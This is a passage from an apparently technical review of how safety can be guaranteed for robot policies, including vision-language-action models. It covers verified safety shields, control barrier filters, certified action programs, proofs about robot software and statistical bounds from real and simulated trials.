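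Under the plan, AI would also do much of the search for proofs, while people would check the specifications and assumptions. AI can help with that checking too, by looking for cases where following a rule doesn't serve its purpose. It might find a glass that stands 6 centimetres from the edge of a tray, where the tray hangs over the edge of the table. Someone then has to decide what the rule should be, and in a home it isn't obvious whether the manufacturer, the owner or a regulator should do so. The programme funds research on how to combine different people's preferences in one specification.

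### A fenced cell and a household

Most of the objections are much weaker for an industrial arm in a fenced cell. The main danger is that the arm hits a person, and engineers can prevent this with two rules: the arm moves only while the gate is closed, and no part of it leaves a fixed volume. The first rule requires one signal from a switch. The second requires the joint angles, which determine the arm's position, and a stopping distance. An arm moving at 2 metres per second that brakes at 10 metres per second squared needs 20 centimetres to stop. Engineers can state both rules without referring to pixels, and a separate controller can enforce them whatever the policy commands.

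The objection that the world is too complicated hardly applies here, because the fence keeps out most of that complexity. Hatfield-Dodds's gap between model and reality remains, but a technician can inspect what is left of it, such as whether the switch works and whether someone has taped it down. The arm could also throw a part over the fence, so the model has to cover the grip and the height of the fence. Engineers know the shapes and weights of the parts inside the cell, so they can even write rules about damage to the product.

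Household robots fall outside the domains that the approach's proponents consider promising. Ammann considers the approach best suited to domains that are scientifically well understood and have no chaotic dynamics, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Ammann also thinks safety for chatbots is probably impossible to specify formally because natural language is so open. A VLA in a kitchen takes instructions in natural language and works among individual people, including small children.

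In a home, engineers can still specify limits on the robot's own body, such as how fast its hand moves, how hard it grips and which areas it may not enter. Joint and force sensors measure most of these quantities directly. The limits would prevent some of the worst injuries but not every accident, since even a slow hand can push a glass off a table.

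## What can be guaranteed by adding a small safety layer that can be verified?

A small component can enforce limits on a robot's speed, position and distance from obstacles because it can get all three from a few sensor readings, without interpreting the whole scene.

### A small network that makes the final choice

Corsi and colleagues call their version FEARL, short for Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning. It splits the policy into two networks. A large controller takes in the camera image and the instruction and produces a short list of numbers, the context vector. A safety network with two layers of 32 units uses the context vector and the safety sensor readings to choose the action.

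In one indoor test, a simulated wheeled robot has to reach one of three coloured areas without hitting anything. The controller is a version of SmolVLA with about 256 million parameters, and its context vector has 16 numbers. A LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser, adds 11 readings of up to 3 metres, spread over the half-circle in front of the robot. A safety network of about 2,000 parameters uses these 27 numbers to choose whether the robot turns left, turns right or drives forward. Five rules restrict the choice. For example, the robot must not drive forward if the three middle rays all read 0.2 metres or less.

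Each rule has to hold for every possible context vector, because the controller may misread the image or the instruction, and no tool can work out which vectors it would then produce. The verifier therefore lets all 16 numbers in the vector vary freely. A rule that holds for all of them holds whatever the controller does, so engineers can retrain the controller without repeating the analysis if they don't change the safety network. A function at the controller's output keeps each number between −1 and 1, which gives the verifier the finite box it needs to search. However, the box also contains vectors the controller never produces, and a rule fails verification if the safety network makes a bad choice on even one of those.

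Training rarely produces a safety network that obeys the rules for every input. Corsi and colleagues address this in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Before deployment, the verifier divides the input space into boxes and certifies those where it finds the network safe. While the robot runs, actions chosen inside a certified box go straight to the motors. Outside those boxes, a shield checks each action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

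| Simulated task | Certified volume | Verification time | Success without / with shield | Violations without / with shield | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 23 s | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 min | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA controller | 91.2% | 45 min | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 1.13% |
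| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 min | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% | 0.74% |

The shield removed every violation in these tests. With the SmolVLA controller, however, it lowered the success rate by 11.9 percentage points to eliminate violations in 2.7 percent of episodes, so the robot lost more than four successful runs for each run in which the shield prevented violations. Corsi and colleagues prove a bound on such losses, but for this controller the bound is at least 44 times the best possible score of an episode, which is too large to rule out any possible loss.

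The rules may explain part of the loss. If obstacles are within 0.2 metres on both the far left and the far right, one rule forbids turning left or driving forward, and another forbids turning right or driving forward. The robot cannot reverse or stop, so every action it has breaks a rule.

### What the certificate covers

FEARL's verifier relies on random sampling, so it doesn't produce a formal guarantee in the sense used so far. It extends ε-ProVe, a tool that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues built for speed in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023). ε-ProVe draws random points from a box and runs the network on each. If no point breaks the rule, it labels the box safe. If some do and others don't, it cuts the box in half and tries again. For a toy network with two inputs, it mapped the safe regions in 0.4 seconds and came within 1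 percent of the true safe area, which an exact method took 234 minutes to compute.

If n random points in a box are all safe, the confidence that at least a share R of the box is safe equals 1 − Rⁿ. In simulation, FEARL uses 3,500 points per box, with a target of at most 0.5 percent unsafe volume. A box that exceeds this limit almost never passes. But if unsafe inputs fill only one ten-thousandth of a box, all 3,500 points miss them about 70 percent of the time. The shield doesn't check actions inside a certified box.

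Corsi and colleagues cut the number of points to 100 for the certificate used on the physical robot and report the same 0.5 percent limit at 97.6 percent confidence. For 100 safe points, the formula of Marzari and colleagues gives only 39 percent confidence in that limit, or a limit of about 3.7 percent per box at 97.6 percent confidence.

A small unsafe volume also doesn't ensure that the robot seldom enters it. Corsi and colleagues prove that the share of steps on which the robot breaks a rule is at most

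ρ · D · μ

where ρ is the unsafe share of the certified volume, μ is the certified share of the whole space, and D measures how strongly the robot's time concentrates in one part of that space. If the robot visited all inputs equally often, D would be 1, and the bound for the SmolVLA controller would be 0.46 percent of steps, or about two steps in an episode of 500. Real robots don't move about their input space like that. If this one uses only half the range of 8 of its 27 inputs, D is at least 256 and the bound exceeds 100 percent.

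For these rules, an easier way to get a firm guarantee is to have the shield check every action and ignore the certificate, since checking five rules against 11 distances takes a few dozen comparisons. The certificate is more useful when a check is slow, for instance when a shield has to search a continuous range of actions many times a second. It also lets engineers estimate before deployment how much the robot will depend on its shield.

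A sound proof may also be feasible. The sentence classifier in the verification competition is about the size of FEARL's safety network, although the classifier's input boxes are much smaller than the full range of a LiDAR.

### Eighteen runs on a real robot

Corsi and colleagues also ran the design on a physical robot in an area of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. This version had no camera. A language model interpreted the instruction, a tracking system supplied the position, and the LiDAR supplied the distances. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 61.1 percent of 18 episodes and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8 percent of episodes.

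If the shield made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would appear only about 2 percent of the time, assuming 18 episodes in each condition. So the shield very likely helped, but how safe it made the robot is much less clear. Zero collisions in 18 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15 percent, at 95 percent one-sided confidence.

The certificate also relies on processed LiDAR readings, which can differ from what is in the room. If a ray returns no valid reading, the software assigns it 3 metres, the value for open space. A dark or mirror-like surface that reflects little light back to the sensor can therefore look like a clear path. The software also averages three to five scans, taken at about ten per second. Suppose a foot appears 0.15 metres ahead, where the sensor had been reading 2 metres. With five scans, the average stays above the 0.2-metre threshold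 until all five show the foot, which takes up to half a second. The robot can travel 12 centimetres in that time at its simulated top speed of 0.25 metres per second.

Each rule also concerns one action at one moment. The robot moves about 6 centimetres per forward step, so stopping 20 centimetres from a wall leaves enough room. No rule covers a person walking toward the robot. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the design also can't enforce the rule about a glass near the table edge.

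### Barrier functions

Many runtime safety filters rely on a control barrier function, which computes a number h from the robot's state. This number stays at or above zero as long as the robot is safe.

Take a robot that drives toward a wall at speed v, with a distance d left, and can brake at up to b metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a good barrier function is the distance it has to spare:

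h = d − v²/(2b)

Using d alone wouldn't work, because a robot 5 centimetres from the wall at full speed has a positive d and no way to avoid the crash. The filter then requires that h never shrink too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease does too, so h can't become negative. Since d falls at rate v and the speed changes at the acceleration a, the condition becomes a limit on a:

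a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Suppose b is 2 metres per second squared, α is 1 per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, so that it needs 25 centimetres to stop. At 1.25 metres from the wall, h is 1 and the limit is zero, so the robot may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 75 centimetres it must brake at 1 metre per second squared or more, and at 25 centimetres it must brake at the full 2. If the policy commands acceleration at 75 centimetres, the filter substitutes the closest allowed value, which is braking at 1. If the policy already brakes at 1.5 there, the filter changes nothing.

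With several joints and obstacles, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the allowed action closest to the proposed one. Sometimes no action meets every condition. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a standard remedy, a slack variable that lets the filter relax a condition in exchange for a penalty. The filter then always returns an action, but the guarantee no longer holds when it uses the slack. The paper also applies the barrier condition to a whole action chunk at once, which suits VLAs better. On a real robot, this version steered the arm around a fragile bottle and still finished the task.

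The proof depends on accurate values of d, v and b. On a wet floor the robot might brake at only 1 metre per second squared. If it begins full braking 25 centimetres from the wall, it hits the wall at about 0.7 metres per second. With normal braking, it hits at about 0.6 metres per second if the sensor overestimates the distance by 10 centimetres or the command arrives a tenth of a second late. Engineers can subtract a margin from h to allow for such errors, but they need to know how large the errors can get.

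A safety filter for a VLA also needs information about which objects are obstacles, because the robot may have to touch a cup while avoiding the vase beside it. KNOWS, a filter described in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), gets this information from the VLA by finding parts of its attention layers that pick out the target object. An object tracker then updates the obstacles' positions as the robot moves. KNOWS needs no retraining and reduced collision rates by up to 43 percent compared with earlier filters. But if the VLA's attention picks out the vase instead of the cup, the filter will let the arm reach for the vase, so the guarantee depends partly on a network that nobody can verify.

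A barrier function can prevent a robot from colliding with tracked objects, entering forbidden zones, or using excessive speed or effort. It can also enforce the speed limits in robot standards. A filter that tracks only distances won't stop the robot from crushing a tomato in its grip or tipping a bowl it is carrying.

### A braking plan in reserve

A filter that checks only the next chunk of actions can approve one that leaves the robot too close to a wall and moving too fast. A backup controller, such as one that brakes to a standstill, prevents this if the filter approves only chunks that leave the robot in a state from which the backup can take over safely.

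*Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) proves that this works. Suppose the robot starts in a state from which it can brake safely. At each decision, it executes a chunk that ends with a safe braking plan or, if it has no such chunk, carries out the braking plan it already has. Either way, it has a safe plan at the next decision, so the same argument applies at every decision for as long as the robot runs.

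The result assumes that obstacles stay still and that the robot moves exactly as predicted. To allow moving obstacles, Moroncelli and Roveda need a limit on the forecast error, which they calibrate on recorded movements, and they assume that the obstacle doesn't react to the robot, although people do. The guarantee also ends once the robot has stood still long enough, since someone can walk into it. In a simulated test with a crossing pedestrian, the robot and the pedestrian made contact in some runs, but all 50 contacts came after the robot had stopped.

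### Choosing instead of correcting

A correction can keep the robot safe and still ruin the task, because the corrected action leads to a situation that wasn't in the policy's training data. A diffusion policy generates different actions from different noise, so a safety layer can choose among several actions instead of correcting one. CAST, a method by Moroncelli and Roveda, draws eight action chunks from an unchanged policy, discards those that fail the barrier condition, and runs the remaining chunk that a separately trained network scores highest. The network doesn't affect which chunks pass, so its errors can't make an approved chunk unsafe.

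In simulated tests of CAST, a robot arm had to move a can while obeying a constraint that the policy's training never included, such as avoiding a moving obstacle or limiting its effort. There were five such constraints, with 200 episodes each. On its own, the policy broke the constraint in up to 73.5 percent of episodes. An ordinary filter reduced this to at most 2.5 percent, and the arm completed the task without a violation in 37 to 61 percent of episodes. With CAST, violations fell to at most 0.5 percent and safe completions rose to between 70 and 89 percent. Sampling 32 chunks instead of eight lowered safe completions by 10 points in one test, because a larger batch contains more bad chunks that the scoring network overrates.

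A safety filter can prevent one kind of accident but cause another. In simulation, a filter kept a quadrotor out of a no-fly zone in every episode, but its corrections to the thrust made the aircraft crash in 56 percent of them. Another filter limited a simulated humanoid's effort by scaling down its joint torques, and the humanoid fell in 74 percent of episodes. The guarantees covered only the no-fly zone and the effort limit, not whether the robots stayed upright.

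### Safe actions that lead to a dead end

Suppose a vehicle can pass an obstacle above or below, and a new keep-out zone blocks the lower route. Every small movement along that route is safe until the vehicle reaches the zone, where the policy has no safe action left except braking. In Moroncelli and Roveda's test of this situation, the vehicle stopped short of its goal in 20 percent of episodes with the ordinary filter and in 15 percent with CAST. They then extended CAST to simulate several decisions ahead and prefer chunks that would probably leave the policy with safe options. With this extension, the vehicle got stuck in 0.4 percent of episodes, but each decision took 10 to 50 times as long.

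*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe dead end as an action that passes the local safety check but leaves the policy no chance of completing the task safely, even if another controller might still be able to. The method intervenes when the policy is about to repeat a movement that has just failed or caused a collision. It then ranks up to a dozen alternatives by the policy's preference, the immediate risk and a rough estimate of what remains possible afterwards.

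Results from a simulated fetching task show why safety should be reported alongside success. Without intervention, the robot succeeded in 48.8 percent of episodes, with an average safety cost of 15.1. A decoder that considered only immediate risk cut the safety cost to 3.0, but success fell to 30.8 percent and episodes became shorter, so the robot was safer partly because it did less. The new method reached 51.2 percent success with a safety cost of 10.8. Across six settings, it lowered the safety cost by 2 to 58 percent and kept the success rate within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. The method provides no certificate, and it relies on safety costs reported by the simulator, which a real robot would have to measure some other way.

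### Filters that predict what will happen

Distance formulas don't cover spills, pushed objects or excessive contact force. To prevent these, a filter has to predict the consequences of an action. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured how good such predictions need to be, starting with a perfect predictor. Before each decision, the filter copied the exact state of the simulator and tried the VLA's action in the copy. If this caused a violation, such as another object moving more than 5 millimetres or a contact force above 200 newtons, the filter tried 15 more candidate actions and two simple escape movements, then chose the option with the fewest violations.

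On one set of long tasks, Bolla raised the share of episodes without a violation from 70.5 to 94.0 percent for π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, while success fell from 88 to 83 percent. In more than 40 percent of the cases where the policy's first choice was unsafe, all 64 candidates that Bolla sampled were also unsafe, so choosing among the policy's own actions often isn't enough. Using only the escape movements, without ranking the other candidates, produced most of the gain.

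Learned predictors did far worse. Bolla trained networks to estimate the danger of each action and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They identified dangerous situations fairly well, scoring up to 0.864, but a network that wasn't given the proposed action scored just as high. A filter needs to rank different actions in the same situation, and on that task the networks scored between 0.551 and 0.560.

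Some researchers build filters on latent world models, which predict the future in a learned, compressed description of the scene, so the filters don't need a formula for a hazard such as a spill. Bolla trained a latent model that ranked actions no better than chance, scoring 0.46 and 0.45. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions for the danger networks contained both safe and unsafe options, so better data might help. For now, these filters can lower the rate of accidents but can't rule any out.

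Even the perfect predictor needs very accurate input. A typical error of 3.18 millimetres in the objects' positions removed 70 percent of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34 percent on another. The method is also too slow for now. The filter took 5 to 8 seconds when the first choice looked unsafe, but the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second.

### Programs with machine-checked conditions

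*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the VLA. A language model writes the conditions for a valid action in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Ordinary software then searches for an action that meets them, and a checker tests it before the robot moves.

For picking up a cup, one condition is that friction must support the weight:

2μN ≥ mg

Here N is the gripping force, μ the friction coefficient, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The system enters uncertain quantities as ranges. If the cup weighs between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms and μ is 0.5, a grip of 3.9 newtons meets the condition even for the heaviest cup. If μ could be as low as 0.3, the grip has to be 6.5 newtons. The checker computes the worst case over all the ranges without rounding, and Lean can then confirm the result as a theorem.

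As a robot controller, LEAP completed 73.8 percent of episodes in RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, and 90.1 percent in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa365. On a real arm, it finished 13 of 15 runs. The checker also correctly predicted which of 30 recorded human-controlled movements would succeed, so engineers could use it to check movements from other sources, such as a VLA's proposals.

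In RoboDojo, the robot executed only plans that Lean had certified, and about a quarter of the episodes still failed. In some of these the system found no plan, but a certified plan can also fail. Fan and colleagues note that the certificate doesn't establish that the true values lie within the ranges, that the robot follows its commands, that the conditions hold between the points checked, or that real contact follows the equations. For example, if the cameras miss that the cup is full, its mass may be 0.8 kilograms, and a certified grip of 5 newtons will then let it slip.

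The certificate also covers only the conditions that the language model has written and those in the physical laws it uses. LEAP's conditions describe the task, the physics and the robot's own limits, so it can exclude a grip too weak for the estimated weight or a movement beyond the joints' range. By default, it treats clearance from other objects as a preference, so a certified movement could pass very close to a child's hand unless someone adds a clearance condition.

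### Proofs about the surrounding software

A robot also runs a lot of conventional code that decodes images, reads sensors, passes messages and computes the safety filter. A bug in this code can freeze an arm mid-movement or let an attacker take control. AI has made it much easier to prove properties of such code.

According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total 180 million lines. They apply to the compiled code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them.

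*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs built from the libraries ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input below 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, but many robots use other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about the complete run of a Linux program on x86, the more complicated design used in most desktop computers and servers.

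Proofs like these could rule out a crash in a robot's image decoder when a camera sends a corrupted picture. They wouldn't show that the decoded picture is correct, or that the policy responds to it safely. A program that runs a VLA can be free of memory errors and still compute the action that knocks over the vase.

Engineers could get more from a proof about the filter's code. They could prove that the braking filter never sends the motors an acceleration above b(αh/v − 1), even with rounding errors, and that no other program can send commands to the motors. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. One assumption in this filter is the value of b, which engineers have to measure by braking the robot on the floors where it will work.

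## What can be guaranteed statistically from a limited number of trials?

Engineers can test a whole VLA by having it repeat its task, counting the failures and calculating how high the true failure rate could still be. The calculation uses only the outcomes, so network size, attention and denoising steps don't appear in the formulas. The number of trials needed depends on how rare failures have to be. For the same target failure rate, ScaleVLA, built on a model with 552 billion parameters, needs no more trials than FEARL's safety network, which has about 2,000 parameters.

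### Bounds from counting failures

Suppose each run fails with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened in the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. The 95 percent confidence level means that evaluators who use this method repeatedly will state a limit below the true failure rate at most 5 percent of the time.

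| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 20 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2 days |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 21 days |
| 299,572 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 208 days |

A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 474,000 trials to reach the last limit, or 329 days.

For records that mix successes and failures, the standard method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. If X is the number of successes in n trials and the robot achieved s, the two ends of the interval satisfy

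P(X ≥ s) = 0.025 at the lower end
P(X ≤ s) = 0.025 at the upper end

At any success rate below the lower end, s or more successes would have a probability of less than 2.5 percent, and the same is true of s or fewer successes at any rate above the upper end. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower end solves p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 83.2 percent, as Gao and colleagues also report. The table's limit for the same record implies a success rate of at least 86.1 percent, which is slightly higher because the limit puts the whole 5 percent risk of error on one side.

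ScaleVLA's charger test shows how wide these intervals are. The policy succeeded in 9 of 10 trials from familiar positions, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 55 to 99.7 percent. It succeeded in 8 of 15 trials from new positions, which is compatible with a rate from 27 to 79 percent. Even if moving the charger made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about 9 percent of the time.

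*PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested vision-language-action models on real robots. These papers most often used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50 percent, and 100 trials reduce it to about 10.

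### A slightly tighter bound

Clopper-Pearson is usually more conservative than it needs to be. Because successes come in whole numbers, the method can't give exactly 95 percent confidence and usually gives more. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) revives a little-used remedy, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. The lower bound then holds with exactly 95 percent confidence, and its average shortfall below the true success rate is the smallest possible for a valid bound. With 50 trials, that average shortfall is at most 11.8 percentage points.

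The method was tested on a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. When objects that weren't red were added, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, which gave a lower bound of 64.1 percent on its true success rate. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the lower bound was 3.5 percent, a small improvement over the 2.8 percent that Clopper-Pearson would have given. An evaluator who redraws the method's random number until the bound looks good loses the guarantee.

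For safety, a graded measurement can be more useful than a count of successes. Suppose the evaluator records the peak contact force in each of 50 runs, and it exceeds 20 newtons in 4 of them (8 percent). A standard inequality, which Vincent and colleagues also tighten, adds a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n), which is 17 percentage points for n = 50. With 95 percent confidence, the force exceeds 20 newtons in at most about 25 percent of all runs, and the same margin applies to all other force levels at once.

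### Comparing policies and stopping early

Testing whether a new policy is better than the old one takes more trials than most people expect, because chance affects both results. If the true success rates are 60 and 70 percent, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of √(0.45/n), where n is the number of trials per policy. A standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if the gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which gives n ≈ 350. The usual, slightly more exact formula gives 356, the figure in Gao and colleagues. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

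An evaluator with a promising but inconclusive result will be tempted to run a few more trials and test again. With an ordinary statistical test, this invalidates the guaranteed limit on false findings, because each repeated test is another opportunity to get a positive result by chance. Testing at five evenly spaced points raises the risk of a false finding from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. In STEP, the method that Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) present in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, the evaluator sets the acceptable risk of a false finding and the largest affordable number of trials in advance. A program then works out which combinations of successes justify stopping after each pair of trials, and it spreads the permitted risk evenly over all the possible stopping points. The researchers applied these rules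 to trials on real robots:

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy or condition | Point at which STEP would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with new and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects more and less often | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
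| The same task, Octo (an open robot policy) and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

Large gaps between policies take few trials to detect. The test needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. If the true rates on the carrot task equal the measured ones, evaluators would have to plan for up to 500 trials per policy.

Counting only successes also throws away information. A policy that completes 90 percent of every task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, built a sequential test, N-SCORE, that accepts any score between 0 and 1. It works like a gambler who starts with one coin and bets repeatedly that the new policy is better. After each pair of trials, the gambler's wealth changes by the factor

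1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies and ξ is the stake, between 0 and 1. If the new policy is no better, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 coins is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 coins is therefore evidence at the 95 percent level, whenever it happens. With a stake of 0.5 and scores of 0.9 against 0.5, each pair multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and the test ends after 17 pairs.

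On data from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated runs, N-SCORE needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50 percent fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, cites a difference between policies that took 80 trials to establish from successes alone and 18 from graded scores. An evaluator could use the same test to compare contact forces or spills. However, showing that one policy spills less than another doesn't show that either spills rarely enough.

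### Adding simulated trials

Simulation shortens the wait. Running in parallel and in real time, 1,000 copies of a simulator finish 299,572 one-minute trials in about five hours.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) uses simulation runs to bound tail risk, which concerns the worst outcomes. Value at risk at the 95 percent level is the cost that only the worst 5 percent of runs exceed. A simple upper bound is the highest cost in 59 runs, because all 59 would miss the worst 5 percent only 4.8 percent of the time. Bounding the worst 1 percent with the same confidence takes 299 runs. Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst 5 percent of runs. Bounding it also requires a known maximum cost, since it's impossible to tell from a limited sample how bad the very worst runs get.

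These bounds hold for a simulator of any complexity, but they assume that it exactly reproduces the randomness of the real world. The researchers also calculate how the bounds weaken if it doesn't. If the real failure rate could be one percentage point higher than the simulated one, a limit of 0.001 percent in simulation becomes 1.001 percent in reality, so the five hours of simulation prove little more than 299 real trials would.

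A developer who tests many policies and deploys the best one needs a further correction. If 20 policies each get a 95 percent bound from separate runs, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 64 percent, and a policy with a wrong bound is likely to look attractive. Raising the confidence of each bound to 99.75 percent solves this, but it doubles the number of failure-free trials each policy needs.

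SureSim uses real trials to correct the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of trials twice, once on the robot and once in a matching simulation, and many more in simulation only. In the simpler of their two versions, the estimate of real performance is

average(real − simulated, over the pairs) + average(simulated, over the additional runs)

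If the robot averages 0.80 in the additional simulations but scores 0.10 lower in reality than in simulation, on average, across the paired trials, the estimate is 0.70. This average difference, called the rectifier, removes the simulator's bias, so the confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor.

The researchers tested SureSim, which combines real and simulated trials, using a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. They scored it on 60 objects with the real robot, averaging five runs for each. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90 percent confidence interval from a width of 0.187 to 0.160, on a scale from 0 to 1. SureSim reached that width with over 25 percent fewer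 real evaluations than the robot alone would have needed. For a version of π0 trained further on seven objects, the reduction was just over 20 percent.

How much simulation helps depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the tomato policy and 0.59 for π0. In another test of π0, the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation didn't help. It helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do.

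More simulation also can't make up for too few pairs. When Badithela and colleagues increased the number of simulated runs to 50,000, the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty was in the rectifier. Even if simulation and reality agreed in all 60 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 4.9 percent of runs, at 95 percent confidence, so the method can't establish a failure limit as low as one in 100,000, no matter how many simulations are run.

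Newer work relaxes other requirements. *X4Val* (2026) trains networks to predict real results from simulations or tests of earlier policies, without matched pairs. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with betting, so the interval stays valid no matter when the evaluator stops testing.

### Conformal prediction

The bounds so far concern a rate or an average. Split conformal prediction instead gives a limit that the next case will probably respect. The evaluator collects n calibration cases, gives each a score (the larger, the worse), sorts the scores and takes the one with rank

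k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable chance of exceeding the limit and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose a robot puts down a cup 19 times, the evaluator measures each placement error in millimetres, and α is 10 percent. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the limit is the 18th smallest error, say 7 millimetres. If the next placement resembles the first 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the first 18, which would make it at most 7 millimetres.

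The argument makes no assumption about how errors are distributed, only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the cases, old and new, is equally likely. Strict limits still require many calibration cases. The rank exceeds n unless there are at least 99 cases at α = 1 percent, or 99,999 at α = one in 100,000.

### A calibrated limit on action changes

Huang and colleagues also applied conformal prediction to the robot-arm policy they had trained to keep a verifier's bounds narrow. Conformal calibration compares only the policy's final actions, so it covers the whole policy from pixels to commands, including the frozen image network that their verifier leaves out.

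The experiments measure how much the policy's commands change if a camera has moved slightly, for instance because its mount has shifted or warmed up. In the main experiment, a simulated arm puts a black bowl into a drawer and closes it. For each of 200 starting situations, the researchers drew one random camera shift of up to one degree and one millimetre, applied it to 16 saved moments from recorded runs, and compared the policy's actions with those for the unshifted camera. The score of a starting situation is the largest change in any movement command over all 16 moments, excluding the gripper's open-or-close command.

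With α = 1 percent, the rank is ⌈201 × 0.99⌉ = 199, so the limit is the second-largest of the 200 scores. Huang and colleagues call it the reachable-action radius. They compared four ways of finishing the training, with three training runs each:

| Final training | Radius in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.231, 0.181, 0.191 | 0.191 |
| Matching the actions across camera views | 0.220, 0.201, 0.186 | 0.201 |
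| Penalising the worst change that an attack finds | 0.173, 0.138, 0.114 | 0.138 |
| Penalising the width of the verifier's range (set-based) | 0.111, 0.113, 0.077 | 0.111 |

Set-based training roughly halved the radius compared with imitation alone, while the policy kept its skill. The attack-based method came closest, but in the run with a radius of 0.173 it fell below the required 85 percent success rate. On 100 new starting situations, the radii held in 99 to 100 percent of cases.

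The paper also proves a link between the verifier's range and the radius. It calibrates a version of the radius that uses the verifier's upper bound on each change instead of the change itself. The median of this version was about 1.9 after set-based training and about 950 after imitation alone. Set-based training thus improved the policy, but even the better value is 17 times the radius measured directly, so the useful number came from sampling.

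Results across ten household tasks were less uniform. The radius was typically half as large as with training on altered images alone, but on the drawer task it was slightly larger (0.293 against 0.250). This comparison used only one training run per task. Larger versions of the flow-matching network had smaller radii (0.105, 0.060 and 0.034), so size didn't hurt here, although it does in verification. But the three versions also had different training targets, so size may not be the cause.

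Like a robustness proof, the radius helps only if the usual command was safe. It also applies to individual moments, not to the closed loop. The 99 percent is an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage from a particular set can be lower. With 200 cases, about one set in 20 produces a radius that covers less than 97.7 percent of new situations.

This also works for large networks. An evaluator could calculate a radius for π0.7 by recording its actions with and without the camera shift. Using the same noise in the action head for both recordings would separate the effect of the camera shift from random variation.

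### Alarms with a known false-alarm rate

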